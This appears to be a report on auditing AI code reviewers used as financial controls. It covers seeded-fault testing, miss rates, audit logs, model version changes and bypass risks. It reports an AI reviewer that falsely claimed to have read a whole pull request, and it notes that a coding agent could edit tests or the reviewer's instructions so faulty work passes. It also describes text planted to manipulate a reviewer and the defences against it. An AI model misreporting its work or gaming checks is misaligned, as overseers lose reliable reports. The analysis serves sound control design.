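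Kosli expected the two models' findings to converge, but over two months they overlapped by only a fifth to a third. Kosli concludes that each model has its own blind spots and that the second adds coverage.

That may be true, but low overlap is weak evidence for it. Models also produce false findings, and two models are unlikely to invent the same ones, which lowers the overlap. Kosli had a one-line change come back with 12 findings, none of them legitimate. If all the findings are real, low overlap means the models are missing many faults. Suppose the two find 90 faults between them, of which 30 appear on both lists. On average, each model has found 60 and missed 30 that the other caught. There may also be faults that neither found, and overlap doesn't count those, even though they are the ones that get through the control.

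Kosli tested six of its specialists on a pull request with a known cross-site scripting risk, a weakness that can let an attacker run code in another user's browser. All six described the code correctly, but none reported the risk, even though their instructions included the relevant standard. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing it, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. One flaw can't establish a correlation, and this one may just have been very hard to spot. But Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the prompt barely affected which tests a model's code failed, and Kohli got nearly the same correlation after rewording prompts, though neither study tried anything as elaborate as Kosli's roles.

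To show that the panel adds independence, Kosli would need a set of changes with known faults. Claude assists with about 80% of the company's pull requests, so the best faults to use would be mistakes that Claude made and people found later. For each fault, Kosli would record which of the 32 runs caught it before the moderator stepped in. It could then compare the number of faults that all 32 runs missed with the number expected from each run's miss rate if the runs were independent.

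Kosli would also need a baseline for the panel. Thirty-two identical runs will find more faults than one, because a model's output varies. Kosli could run Claude 32 times with a general instruction to review the code, and then run the 16 roles twice each on Claude alone. If the general reviews caught as many faults as the full panel, neither the roles nor Gemini would be adding much. If the roles helped but Gemini didn't, Kosli could use Claude alone.

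The panel's final verdict needs testing too, because Kosli now counts a finding only if a second model reads the file and confirms it. This should remove many false alarms, but it could also discard a real fault that only one model can recognise. Confirming a fault at a given line is easier than finding it, so few real faults may be lost this way.

Kosli's other fixes rely less on the models' judgement. One reviewer reported reading a whole pull request when it had read only about five of the 15 files. Kosli now makes every reviewer list the lines it has read, and conventional software compares that list with the change. Reviewers must also report on each standard separately. These rules make it more likely that every reviewer reads the whole change and checks it against every standard, which is useful even if the reviewers still make the same errors as each other.

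### Fixed rules and tests

A conventional test checks the program's behaviour against a stated answer, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of the code. Zietsman planted five faults that broke specialist rules in fields such as aviation and medical coding, and had four AI reviewers examine each one five times. Tests written from the rules caught all five faults. All four reviewers missed a violation of a rule about which diagnosis code may come first in every run. Claude also missed swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and said in all five runs that the wrong values were the official ones, while Gemini caught that fault every time.

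The comparison favours the tests, because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the faults were. In practice, a test finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for. Still, the result suggests a sensible division of work. The storage company knows how a bill should round, so someone in billing can write down the correct charges for 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 gigabytes before the coding agent starts. Any program that rounds everything up will then fail the test, even if its author and reviewer both think it is correct.

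The charges should come from the contract, not from the coding agent's ticket. Fixed rules can also create shared errors. For example, the quotation rule in Gun's pipeline discarded four correct answers.

### Whether human reviewers are more independent

Supporters of AI review can reply that people share blind spots too. Engineers on one team learn from each other, follow the same conventions and may all misunderstand the customer contract in the same way. Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents repeated one from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program separately. The programmers' versions also failed together far more often than independence would predict. So an auditor who requires two models to be statistically independent is setting a standard that two people may not meet.

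Some evidence suggests that people are less alike than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three suppliers, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to four to six independent votes, compared with about two for the models. But these people were drawn from a crowd and were not colleagues. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled answers, which removes any habits that particular people share. The panels were then judged against the majority view of the same people.

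A fair comparison would use mistakes that the coding agent makes in the company's own code. The proposed reviewing model and several engineers from the team would separately review the same changes with the same documents, and the engineers would have only as much time as they normally get. The company would count how many of the agent's mistakes each reviewer missed and how many were missed by all of them. It should also include some correct changes, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

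Reviewers should be compared by the share of the agent's mistakes they miss, because a reviewer who is often wrong can miss many of them even when the correlation between their errors and the agent's is low. If the coding agent is wrong on 10% of changes, an engineer who is wrong on 30%, with a correlation of 0.1, would miss about 44% of the agent's mistakes. A model that is wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, would miss about 38%. If the model were wrong on 10% instead, it would miss 55%, and the engineer would be the better check.

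## Measuring what an AI reviewer misses

To calculate an AI reviewer's miss rate, a company has to know how many faulty changes the reviewer received and how many of those it approved. The company can count approvals from its logs, but it doesn't know how many approved changes were faulty, because some faults remain unnoticed in the code.

Suppose the storage company's AI reviewer handles 1,000 changes in a quarter, of which 50 contain a fault. It rejects 30 of the faulty changes and 10 of the sound ones, and approves the remaining 960. Its miss rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, but the company sees only the 960 approvals. If an engineer repeats the reviews and approves all 1,000 changes, the two agree on 96% of them. If someone notices three of the 20 missed faults and an engineer reverts those changes, the revert rate is 0.3%. A worse reviewer could agree with the engineer more often. If it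 had missed 45 of the 50 faults, it would have approved 985 changes and agreed with the engineer on 98.5%, and the revert rate would probably still be below 1%.

The 20 faulty changes the model approved are false approvals, and the 10 sound changes it rejected are false rejections. An auditor cares more about false approvals because the control exists to prevent them, whereas a false rejection mostly wastes an engineer's time. Vercel's risk labels err towards "high" for the same reason, according to Phamous and colleagues.

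The company still has to count false rejections, because engineers who get too many will try to bypass the reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, identifies false rejection as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

### Planting known faults

A seeded-error test supplies the missing count of faulty changes. The company plants known faults, sends the changes through review and counts how many the reviewer approves.

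A test of the reviewer should start with a list of the kinds of fault that the control is supposed to stop. For billing code, the list might include wrong rounding, a price from the wrong tier, usage counted twice and a credit left off the bill. Someone should also write down which contract term or rule each planted fault breaks, because a vague answer key makes the results hard to interpret. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI reviewers on 90 patches (proposed code fixes) from coding agents. They labelled each patch right or wrong by running a strict set of tests, and a later check changed 11 of the 90 labels. Even after that, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may not have called for the behaviour that the tests required, so a reviewer that approved one of those patches may have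 been right.

The planted faults also need to look like real ones. Breaking working code is easy, for example by flipping a comparison, but *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial bugs hid the reviewers' misses, and it recommends real defects where possible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected real defects by looking for bugs that developers had fixed and tracing the corrected lines back to the pull request that introduced them. They then gave AI reviewers that pull request as it stood before the merge. When they checked 40 of these bugs by hand, 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have caught. They advise companies to build a test set from their own code in the same way.

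History, though, contains only the faults that someone eventually noticed. The storage company should add some faults that could stay hidden for years, such as an overcharge of a few cents.

The reviewer shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested. The faulty changes should arrive by the usual route, mixed with sound ones, and with the usual instructions and documents. Yang and colleagues didn't tell the models that a bug existed. They also deleted the repository's later history and restricted internet access so that the models couldn't look up the fix. If the code is public, a model may also remember the fix. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the problem descriptions. Of the lines in the official fixes that it couldn't have copied from those descriptions, it reproduced 67%. Remembering a fix didn't seem to make the model stricter. It approved 71% of the wrong patches when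 its review drew on a remembered fix and 46% otherwise, although the remembered cases may have been harder.

The storage company largely avoids this problem because its code is private, but the people who write the reviewer's instructions shouldn't see the test set, or they may tune the instructions to it. The company should also run the test in a copy of the repository, since a planted fault that gets through review could otherwise reach customers.

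When counting, the company should check whether each rejection names the planted fault. If the reviewer objects to something harmless, the coding agent may fix that and resubmit, and the real fault may pass the second time. Rejections for the wrong reason were rare in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), where 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections identified the planted change. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that existing review systems struggle with defects whose evidence changes over several rounds of comments and revisions, so some of the planted faults should first appear in a revision.

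The company needs separate results for each risk class, because an average can hide a weakness. A reviewer could do very well on styling and badly on billing. In Yang and colleagues' test, the odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other information. Every new model also needs a new test, even if it is better overall. Yang and colleagues found that some upgrades that improved results overall did worse on up to 8.9% of bugs.

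### How many faults to plant

If the true miss rate is *p* and the company plants *n* faults, the probability that the reviewer catches all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A reviewer with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 faults with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. A reviewer that misses 5% or more would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 faults the probability is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

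If the reviewer misses one fault, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one miss:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

At a miss rate of 5%, this total first falls below 5% when *n* is 93. The same method gives the other sample sizes:

| Faults missed | Planted faults needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
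| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose the sample size before the test. Suppose it plants 59 faults and the reviewer misses one, so the company plants 34 more and the reviewer catches them all. One miss in 93 appears to pass. But a reviewer with a 5% miss rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing a test that allows this second attempt, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Good reviewers also often fail small tests. A reviewer that misses 2% of faults on average has about a 70% chance of missing at least one of 59 planted faults, and so failing. If the company plants 124 faults and allows two misses, its chance of passing rises from about 30% to about 55%.

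This assumes that the planted faults resemble a random sample of the faults the company cares about. Fifty-nine versions of one rounding mistake are closer to one fault than to 59, because a reviewer that misses one will probably miss the rest. A company that wants the same assurance for each of three risk classes needs to plant 59 faults in each, or 177 in all.

The same arithmetic explains Vercel's upper limit of 0.6% on its true revert rate, which rests on no reverts in 671 changes. The formula above gives about 0.45%, and Vercel's figure is slightly more cautious because it is the top of a two-sided interval. Intercom's pilot of just over 100 changes without a revert gives a limit of about 3%. Both limits apply only to reverts, and the share of faulty changes could be higher. If engineers revert only one faulty change in ten, a revert rate of 0.6% means that 6% of the changes are faulty.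 Neither company has published the proportion of faulty changes that its engineers revert, so these limits can't be converted into limits on faulty changes. The miss rate is a separate measure, the share of all faulty changes that the reviewer approves. In the example of 1,000 changes, about 2% of the approved changes were faulty, but the reviewer had missed 40% of the faults.

### How much recent models miss

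Public code-review benchmarks are much like seeded-error tests, but they use bugs from real projects. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 98 public repositories. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure matters more to an auditor because those bugs had already got past one review.

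The reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on two large private repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public code, but this difference explained only a fifth of the performance gap. The reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Running code made up only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described what it was supposed to do. A coding agent that misunderstands the rounding rule could mislead its reviewer in the same way, by confidently describing the rule it meant to write.

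These results are counts of comments, which don't necessarily block a merge. Shen and colleagues instead tested reviewers' verdicts on 90 patches for Django, a widely used web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The reviewers were three recent Claude models, which could run the code and write their own tests. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

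| Model | Wrong patches approved at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 6% of the correct patches at every setting, so its errors were mostly accepting incorrect patches, which is the kind of error an auditor cares about. The results also show that lowering the effort setting to save money changes the control, even though the model's name stays the same.

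The miss rate on ordinary work is probably below 45%. The study deliberately used difficult patches that had already passed one set of tests, and some of the approvals counted as false may have been correct, because the answer key is disputed. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 33% to 58%, because it is based on only 55 wrong patches. Still, a company most needs a reviewer to catch the faults that tests miss. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong, as in their source data for Django, approval by Opus at medium effort raises the chance that a patch is correct from 83% to 91%. That is a useful improvement, but about one approved patch in eleven would still be wrong.

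*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 174 known defects. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the models scoring the reviews rated 78% of its comments useful. Some of those comments may have identified other real faults. But a company that evaluates a reviewer by surveying its engineers about the comments could easily end up with a popular tool that misses most of the defects it should catch.

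On these tests, reviewers missed 28% to 92% of the known faults, depending on the model, the code and what counts as a fault. The storage company can't infer its own miss rate from any of these tests.

### Steady verdicts and confident ones

An AI reviewer can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. This matters because a company without an answer key might run its reviewer several times and report how often the verdicts match. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews and no verdict changed, yet Opus approved 45% of the wrong patches at that setting.

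*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) looked at the reasons behind repeated verdicts. Shergadwala works at Workday, which makes personnel software, and the study covered writing performance reviews and career statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model wrote texts for 80 fictional employees. The same four models then judged whether each text followed its instructions, such as staying within a word limit or using a constructive tone. The study kept random variation as low as the models' settings allowed. Each model judged all 320 texts 90 times, for 115,200 judgements in total.

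The judges repeated their own verdicts more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied. When checking whether a performance review was within 200 words, a judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the text both times. On average, only 19% of a judge's runs agreed on the most common count. Agreement on reasons was over 90% when the judge had to find particular items in the text, such as an employee's listed skills, and ranged from 35% to 83% for tone and style.

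Many of the verdicts may have been right anyway. A text of 150 words passes a 200-word limit even if the judge miscounts by 40, and Shergadwala measured stability without checking accuracy. The models are also old now. But an invented count can't show whether a text close to the limit meets it, and an auditor who reads the count in a log might take it as evidence that someone had counted the words. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary software to check anything it can verify, such as the total on a test bill.

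Agreement among many models can be just as misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Another shortcut is to have people check only the answers that the model is least confident in. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested this on three small open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Each model solved problems from two standard mathematics collections and then judged whether its own answers were correct. Gulati and Wunder ranked the answers by the probability that the model gave to "yes". A person who reviewed the lowest 5% would catch between 8% and 31% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the collection, compared with about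 5% if the same number were chosen at random.

Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for what remains. If a share π of all answers is wrong, and reviewing a share *b* of the answers catches a share *R* of the wrong ones, then the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

π(1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

Meta's Llama model got 17.8% of the easier problems wrong, and the 5% of answers it was least confident in contained 12% of its errors. If reviewers check only that 5%, the formula gives an error rate of 16.5% for the rest, barely below the 17.8% with no review.

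A detector that read the model's internal activity did better, catching 10% to 49% of the errors. But it ranked the answers less accurately in all six cases when it was trained on one collection and used on the other, with different model settings. The paper advises retesting such a score after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. Stronger models may be better at detecting their own mistakes than these three were.

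### Salesforce and Claude Code

Salesforce has published some of the most detailed rules for deciding when an AI check may block a merge. In *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, Cazalet, who leads software engineering at Salesforce's MuleSoft business, describes a system used there called Golden Gate. Each of its AI checks looks for one type of problem, such as a change that quietly switches off a security tool. Before a check can block a merge, MuleSoft runs it at least three times on the same set of real pull requests and keeps only the findings that recur in more than half of the runs. At least 95% of these must be genuine. The team also tests the check on five or more repositories and audits a sample of its findings.

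These rules have stopped MuleSoft from releasing at least one bad check. It kept describing routine maintenance as a risk to the whole system, and only 45% of its findings were genuine. In one 30-day period, the released checks ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 pull requests, and developers rejected less than half a percent of the findings as false.

All of these figures measure false alarms. A check that reported one real fault and missed a thousand others would still score 100% on the 95% rule. MuleSoft also tests its checks on code samples with known weaknesses, so it could probably calculate a miss rate, but Cazalet doesn't give one.

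The majority rule is good at removing random false alarms, but it also removes some real faults. If a check reports a fault in 40% of its runs, the fault has a 78% chance of being reported at least once in three runs but only a 35% chance of being reported in a majority of them. MuleSoft applies the rule only while it is qualifying a check, so the vote doesn't suppress any live findings. However, the 95% figure describes findings that passed a vote. If the live check runs once per pull request, it will also report some that wouldn't have passed.

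Anthropic has published actual miss rates, for AI that approves actions instead of code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its coding agent, Claude Code, can work without asking the user to approve each command. Before the agent does something potentially harmful, such as deleting files outside the project or sending data to another server, a classifier decides whether to allow it. A quick filter looks at the action first. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action at greater length and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both arrangements:

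| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That may be sensible for a product whose users would switch it off if it interrupted them constantly. If the classifier were a company's control, an auditor might prefer the first row.

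The classifier missed real cases at three times the rate of artificial ones. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a company that had tested only artificial leaks would have thought much better of its classifier. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on real cases "the honest number", though 9 misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so this test, too, leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

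In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake with a vague ticket and treat a request for simpler billing code as permission to change what customers pay.

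Auto mode is now the default for most individual and team subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Citing Anthropic's August 2026 figures, the software vendor Hyrax reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a newer test, a miss rate of 11%. The earlier test, with a miss rate of 17%, used different commands, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier improved. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says the classifier held up against attacks by outside testers but gives no numbers.

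### Who decides what is tolerable

Anthropic says whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement for users who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action by hand. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

A tolerable miss rate has to be based on the harm that the missed faults could do. The tolerable rate of deviation that auditors use in sampling doesn't determine this, because it usually concerns missing approvals rather than wrong ones. Suppose 20 of the storage company's billing changes each year contain a fault that its automated tests don't catch. A reviewer with a 5% miss rate lets through about one a year, and one with a 45% miss rate lets through about nine. Nine might be tolerable if the company compares a sample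 of bills with the contracts every month and corrects any errors before it closes its accounts, but even one might be too many if it affected every customer and nobody would notice it.

It is unclear who should make that judgement. Management knows the most about its costs and its other controls, but it saves money by setting a loose limit. Vercel and MuleSoft both chose their own thresholds. The company that supplies the model wants to sell it. An auditor has less reason to be lenient, but one who sets the limit comes close to designing a control that they will later have to test. Researchers have offered only general advice. Pereira and colleagues think that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide on merges, while Yang and colleagues would let the AI work alone on narrow, low-consequence changes, but neither group proposes a number.

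Instead of setting a numerical limit on missed faults, the storage company could require its AI reviewer to miss no more than its engineers do. It would then have to plant the same faults in the engineers' work queue, also without warning. The engineers might miss so many that matching them would seem too low a standard.

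## Records and safeguards an auditor would ask for

A seeded-error test measures one version of an AI reviewer at one point in time. To rely on the reviewer for a whole year, an auditor also needs evidence that the tested version reviewed every change that reached customers, and that nobody bypassed it. The company has to collect most of this evidence as the work happens, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time the auditor arrives.

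### One change, from request to release

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, which the PCAOB describes as following a transaction from its origin through the company's processes, using the same documents and systems that staff use. Suppose the auditor chooses the storage company's rounding change, which the AI reviewer approved on 14 May.

An auditor testing a change needs to know whether the list it came from is complete. The deployment software is a better source for that list than the reviewer's log, which leaves out anything the reviewer never saw. Suppose the deployment software lists 3,900 changes for the year but the log contains only 3,860 approvals, because the pipeline merged forty changes while the model's server was down in March. The auditor would match changes to approvals one by one, because the totals could be equal even if one change shipped without review and another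 was approved but never shipped.

An auditor would also ask whether the AI reviewer saw the code that shipped, because a coding agent can add a correction after the approval. Version-control software gives each saved version of the code an identifier calculated from its contents, so the auditor can compare the identifier on the approval with that of the last version before the merge. The company should also keep a copy of anything else the reviewer read, such as the customer contract, in case someone later amends the original.

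The auditor needs the model version, settings and instructions to establish which reviewer gave the verdict. For AI that affects areas of significant impact, COSO recommends a "bill of materials" that can include logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. The software that calls the model should record the version, because a model asked to name its version may get it wrong. The effort setting matters too, because the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study approved more wrong patches at lower effort. The record should include the exact text of the instructions in force on 14 May and the name of whoever approved it.

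The verdict can be short. Vercel's classifier returns quotations from the changed code, a brief rationale, a list of what changed and a risk level. The company should keep every verdict on a change, including the rejections. If verdicts vary between runs, someone could resubmit a faulty change until it passes, and an auditor could detect this only from a log that includes the rejections.

An auditor would ask for test results to see whether anything besides a model's opinion supports the change. The tests must have run on the version that was merged. The auditor should also check whether the pull request edited the tests, because a coding agent that misread the contract could make a failing test pass by changing the expected charge.

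The merge event establishes whether approval came before release. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* describes auditors checking each ticket for testing, approvals and their timing relative to deployment. Accurate clocks matter more as the process gets faster. At Intercom, code reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after the merge, so if two systems' clocks differ by 15 minutes, an approval given after release could appear to have come before it.

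Finally, the auditor would look at how the company handled exceptions. According to *SOC 2 and ISO compliance for code review*, a guide by Qodo, which sells AI code review, the record of a dismissed reviewer finding should give the reason, the approver, any compensating control and an expiry date. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) list a process for approving urgent changes among the points of focus for CC8.1, and Qodo expects a follow-up review after each emergency. For the forty March changes, the storage company would have to show that it noticed the gap, reviewed the changes afterwards and stopped the pipeline from merging without a verdict.

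Intercom writes that auditors expect the same evidence whether a human or an AI approved the change. It records the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge event, and adds a searchable label to AI-approved changes. These records would be enough for a human reviewer, whose training and role the auditor can look up separately. For an AI reviewer, an auditor learns very little from the account name without the model version and instructions. Intercom may well keep those too, but it doesn't list them.

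All of this depends on the log being trustworthy. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's paper on AI agents in accounting, recommends that management control the logs' completeness, accuracy, retention, access, clock settings and resistance to tampering. The coding agent and the engineers whose work is under review should not be able to edit the logs. The auditor could also compare the log with the model supplier's usage records, which should show a request for each verdict. If the storage company exports those records for the auditor, the auditor has to consider whether anyone could have altered them on the way. The PCAOB's amendments, as published in the Federal Register (2024), specify auditors' responsibilities for evaluating external information that a company provides electronically. Some companies ask suppliers to retain none of their data, which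 protects their code but may leave the supplier with few records for the auditor to compare.

### What the model's reasons prove

Suppose the log entry for the rounding change includes the sentence "Rounding matches section 4 of the customer contract." The entry is good evidence that the model produced that sentence, but it doesn't establish that the model compared the code with section 4, or that the comparison led to the approval.

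A language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Vercel has its model write the quotations first and the risk level last, which Phamous and colleagues say forces it to reason about the code before classifying it. With this order, the quotations can affect the verdict, but the model could still respond mainly to something it never mentions, such as a confident description of the change, while quoting relevant lines.

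The AI reviewer's explanation is useful as a list of claims to check. Ordinary software can confirm that each quoted line appears in the code change. If the explanation cites a rounding rule in section 4 of a contract, the auditor can read that section, then rerun the review with a different rule in the contract. If the reviewer still approves the change and cites section 4, it probably isn't comparing the code with the contract.

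A separate check is needed to confirm that the model received the whole change. Vercel's classifier defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. That is reasonable when the input is complete, but if a software fault cut off half the change, the missing half could contain the evidence. A record of how much text the software sent would reveal the problem, but the model's rationale probably wouldn't.

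Uniqus leaves open whether a model's explanation can be relied on. It asks whether a company has kept the source evidence, an independent validation and a clear record of the action taken. With all three, an auditor can assess the approval without deciding whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

### When the reviewer changes during the year

Uniqus describes five ways an AI process can change. The company may edit its instructions or thresholds. The supplier may move it to a new model version, or the service may start behaving differently under the same name. User corrections may feed back into the system, and the data the process reads may change while the model and instructions stay the same.

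Feedback is easy to overlook as a source of change because it looks like good practice. Intercom's engineers mark whether the agent's comments were helpful, and their responses continuously refine the guidance it follows. This probably improves the agent, but it also means that the agent approving changes in December follows different guidance from the agent the company tested in January, even though nobody may have deliberately replaced it.

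An edit doesn't always create a new control. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions is unlikely to matter, although someone other than the editor should confirm that. Uniqus would treat the old and new configurations as separate controls if the control depends on the model's behaviour to prevent or detect a misstatement. This will usually be true of an AI reviewer, because its verdict is the control.

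Suppose the storage company moves to a new model on 10 June and adds a rule about customer credits to the instructions on 1 September. The company would then have used three different reviewers that year. The first handled about 1,700 changes, including the rounding change, the second about 900, and the third about 1,300. A single accuracy test in October would cover only the third reviewer.

How much this matters depends on how long a period the audit covers. The type 2 SOC 2 report on the forum software Discourse (2026) covers 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026, long enough for a supplier to release several models. An auditor who relied on the storage company's reviewer over a period like that would need evidence for each configuration.

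For the opinion on ICFR, which concerns a single date, the PCAOB lets the auditor skip testing a control that has been replaced if the new one meets the same objectives and has been in effect long enough to test. The storage company's auditor could therefore concentrate on the September version. But if the auditor also wants to rely on the control to reduce other work on the year's revenue figures, the PCAOB requires evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance, so the auditor would need evidence about the first two reviewers as well.

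By then the first model may no longer exist. Uniqus points out that nobody may be able to reproduce a withdrawn version's output, so the historical record has to be sufficient without rerunning the model. The storage company should finish testing a model before its supplier withdraws it and keep the results, including the faults it planted and the model's verdict on each. Without those results, an engineer could still re-review a sample of the changes approved before June. That would give some evidence about those changes, but it is a poor way to find out how many faults the old model would have missed.

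With version pinning, the company requests one fixed version of the model by name instead of whichever version the supplier currently recommends. This prevents routine upgrades from changing the reviewer, but the supplier can still withdraw the pinned version, and the company can still change its own instructions to the model.

If the supplier doesn't offer fixed versions, Uniqus suggests a controlled probe: running the same set of items regularly and comparing the results with a baseline. If the storage company does this every Monday and the verdicts shift, it has about 75 changes from the past week to recheck. The probe can't establish exactly when or why the behaviour changed. A small probe can also miss the shift. If an update alters one verdict in twenty, a probe of 20 randomly chosen pull requests has a 36% chance of showing no difference.

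Any change that could affect verdicts should trigger a new accuracy test before the new version starts approving work. In one of COSO's examples, a retrained expense-monitoring model can return to service only after people test it side by side with the previous version and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off. Intercom could apply this to its guidance by releasing the engineers' corrections once a month. The agent would improve a little more slowly, but an auditor would have twelve versions a year to consider instead of hundreds.

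The company also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the reviewer. COSO recommends keeping a version history and a rollback plan for prompts and other settings. Rolling back the reviewer doesn't undo its approvals, so the log has to identify the changes that need another review. At the storage company, that would be about 43 changes if a bad version ran for four days. The company can't roll back if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the plan should include human review as a fallback.

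Switching models late in the year can leave the auditor with little to test, even when the new model is better. If the storage company switches on 10 December and its year ends on 31 December, the auditor has only three weeks of operation to test. The PCAOB sets no minimum number of days, and the new reviewer would have handled over 200 changes in that time, which may be enough for a control that operates so often. A cautious company would still switch in October or wait until January.

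### Who can change or bypass the reviewer

COSO advises separating the job of configuring an AI from the job of approving its output. This is harder when an AI does the approving, because configuring the reviewer can amount to approving changes in advance. Someone who writes "accept any rounding method that the ticket requests" into the reviewer's instructions has in effect approved all future changes of that kind.

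The storage company could apply the advice by barring the engineers whose code is reviewed and the people who decide escalated cases from editing the reviewer's settings. A separate platform team could make the edits, and the head of billing engineering, who owns the control, could authorise them but shouldn't be able to put them into effect alone. Uniqus calls an untracked prompt edit "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English", and the auditor would want prompt edits to get the same approval as any other change to a control.

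The AI reviewer's instructions often sit in the same repository as the code, so a coding agent could propose an edit to them in an ordinary pull request. The repository should require a named person to approve changes to those files. The reviewer should also load its instructions from the approved version, not from the pull request it is reviewing.

Thresholds need the same protection because changing one number can greatly affect what the reviewer approves. If the storage company's reviewer may approve changes with a risk score below 30, raising the limit to 60 could let billing changes through even if the instructions stay the same. The auditor should ask for the history of the setting, since someone could raise the limit on Friday and restore it on Monday, and the current value would not show it.

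Anyone who has the AI reviewer's password or access key could also bypass the review by approving a change under its name. Uniqus recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the privileges it needs, and prohibiting shared human credentials. The auditor can test for misuse by matching each approval in the repository to a request in the model log. An approval with no matching request probably came from a person or another program.

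Administrators may be able to merge without the reviewer. A few probably need this power because the reviewer can fail during an emergency. The auditor would compare every use with the emergency records and look for periods when someone had switched off the blocking rule. The AICPA's points of focus support this by including processes that detect changes to configuration parameters and unauthorised changes to configuration files.

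A company with four engineers may be unable to separate all these roles. The AICPA allows alternative controls where segregation isn't practical, and the PCAOB recognises that smaller companies may meet their objectives in other ways. The finance manager could receive an automatic list of every change to the reviewer's settings and ask about each one. This is weaker than preventing the changes, especially if the finance manager doesn't understand the list, but it makes it harder for an engineer to alter the reviewer secretly.

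### Text meant to sway the reviewer

Because a language model reads sentences, the material it reviews can contain text meant to influence its verdict. That text could be in code, a change description or a document from outside the company. It would not affect a conventional three-way match, which compares fields and ignores everything else on the invoice. COSO counts this kind of manipulation among the new fraud risks that companies should assess.

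Vercel's safeguards mostly limit what a manipulated model could do. Its classifier has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other services. It can return only two risk levels, which lead either to approval or to a warning comment. If the model fails or gives an invalid answer, the change goes to a human reviewer. Changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, receive a risk label but never automatic approval. Vercel also removes invisible characters from the model's input. Each time it deploys the system, it runs three manipulation scenarios, and the model has to pass all of them.

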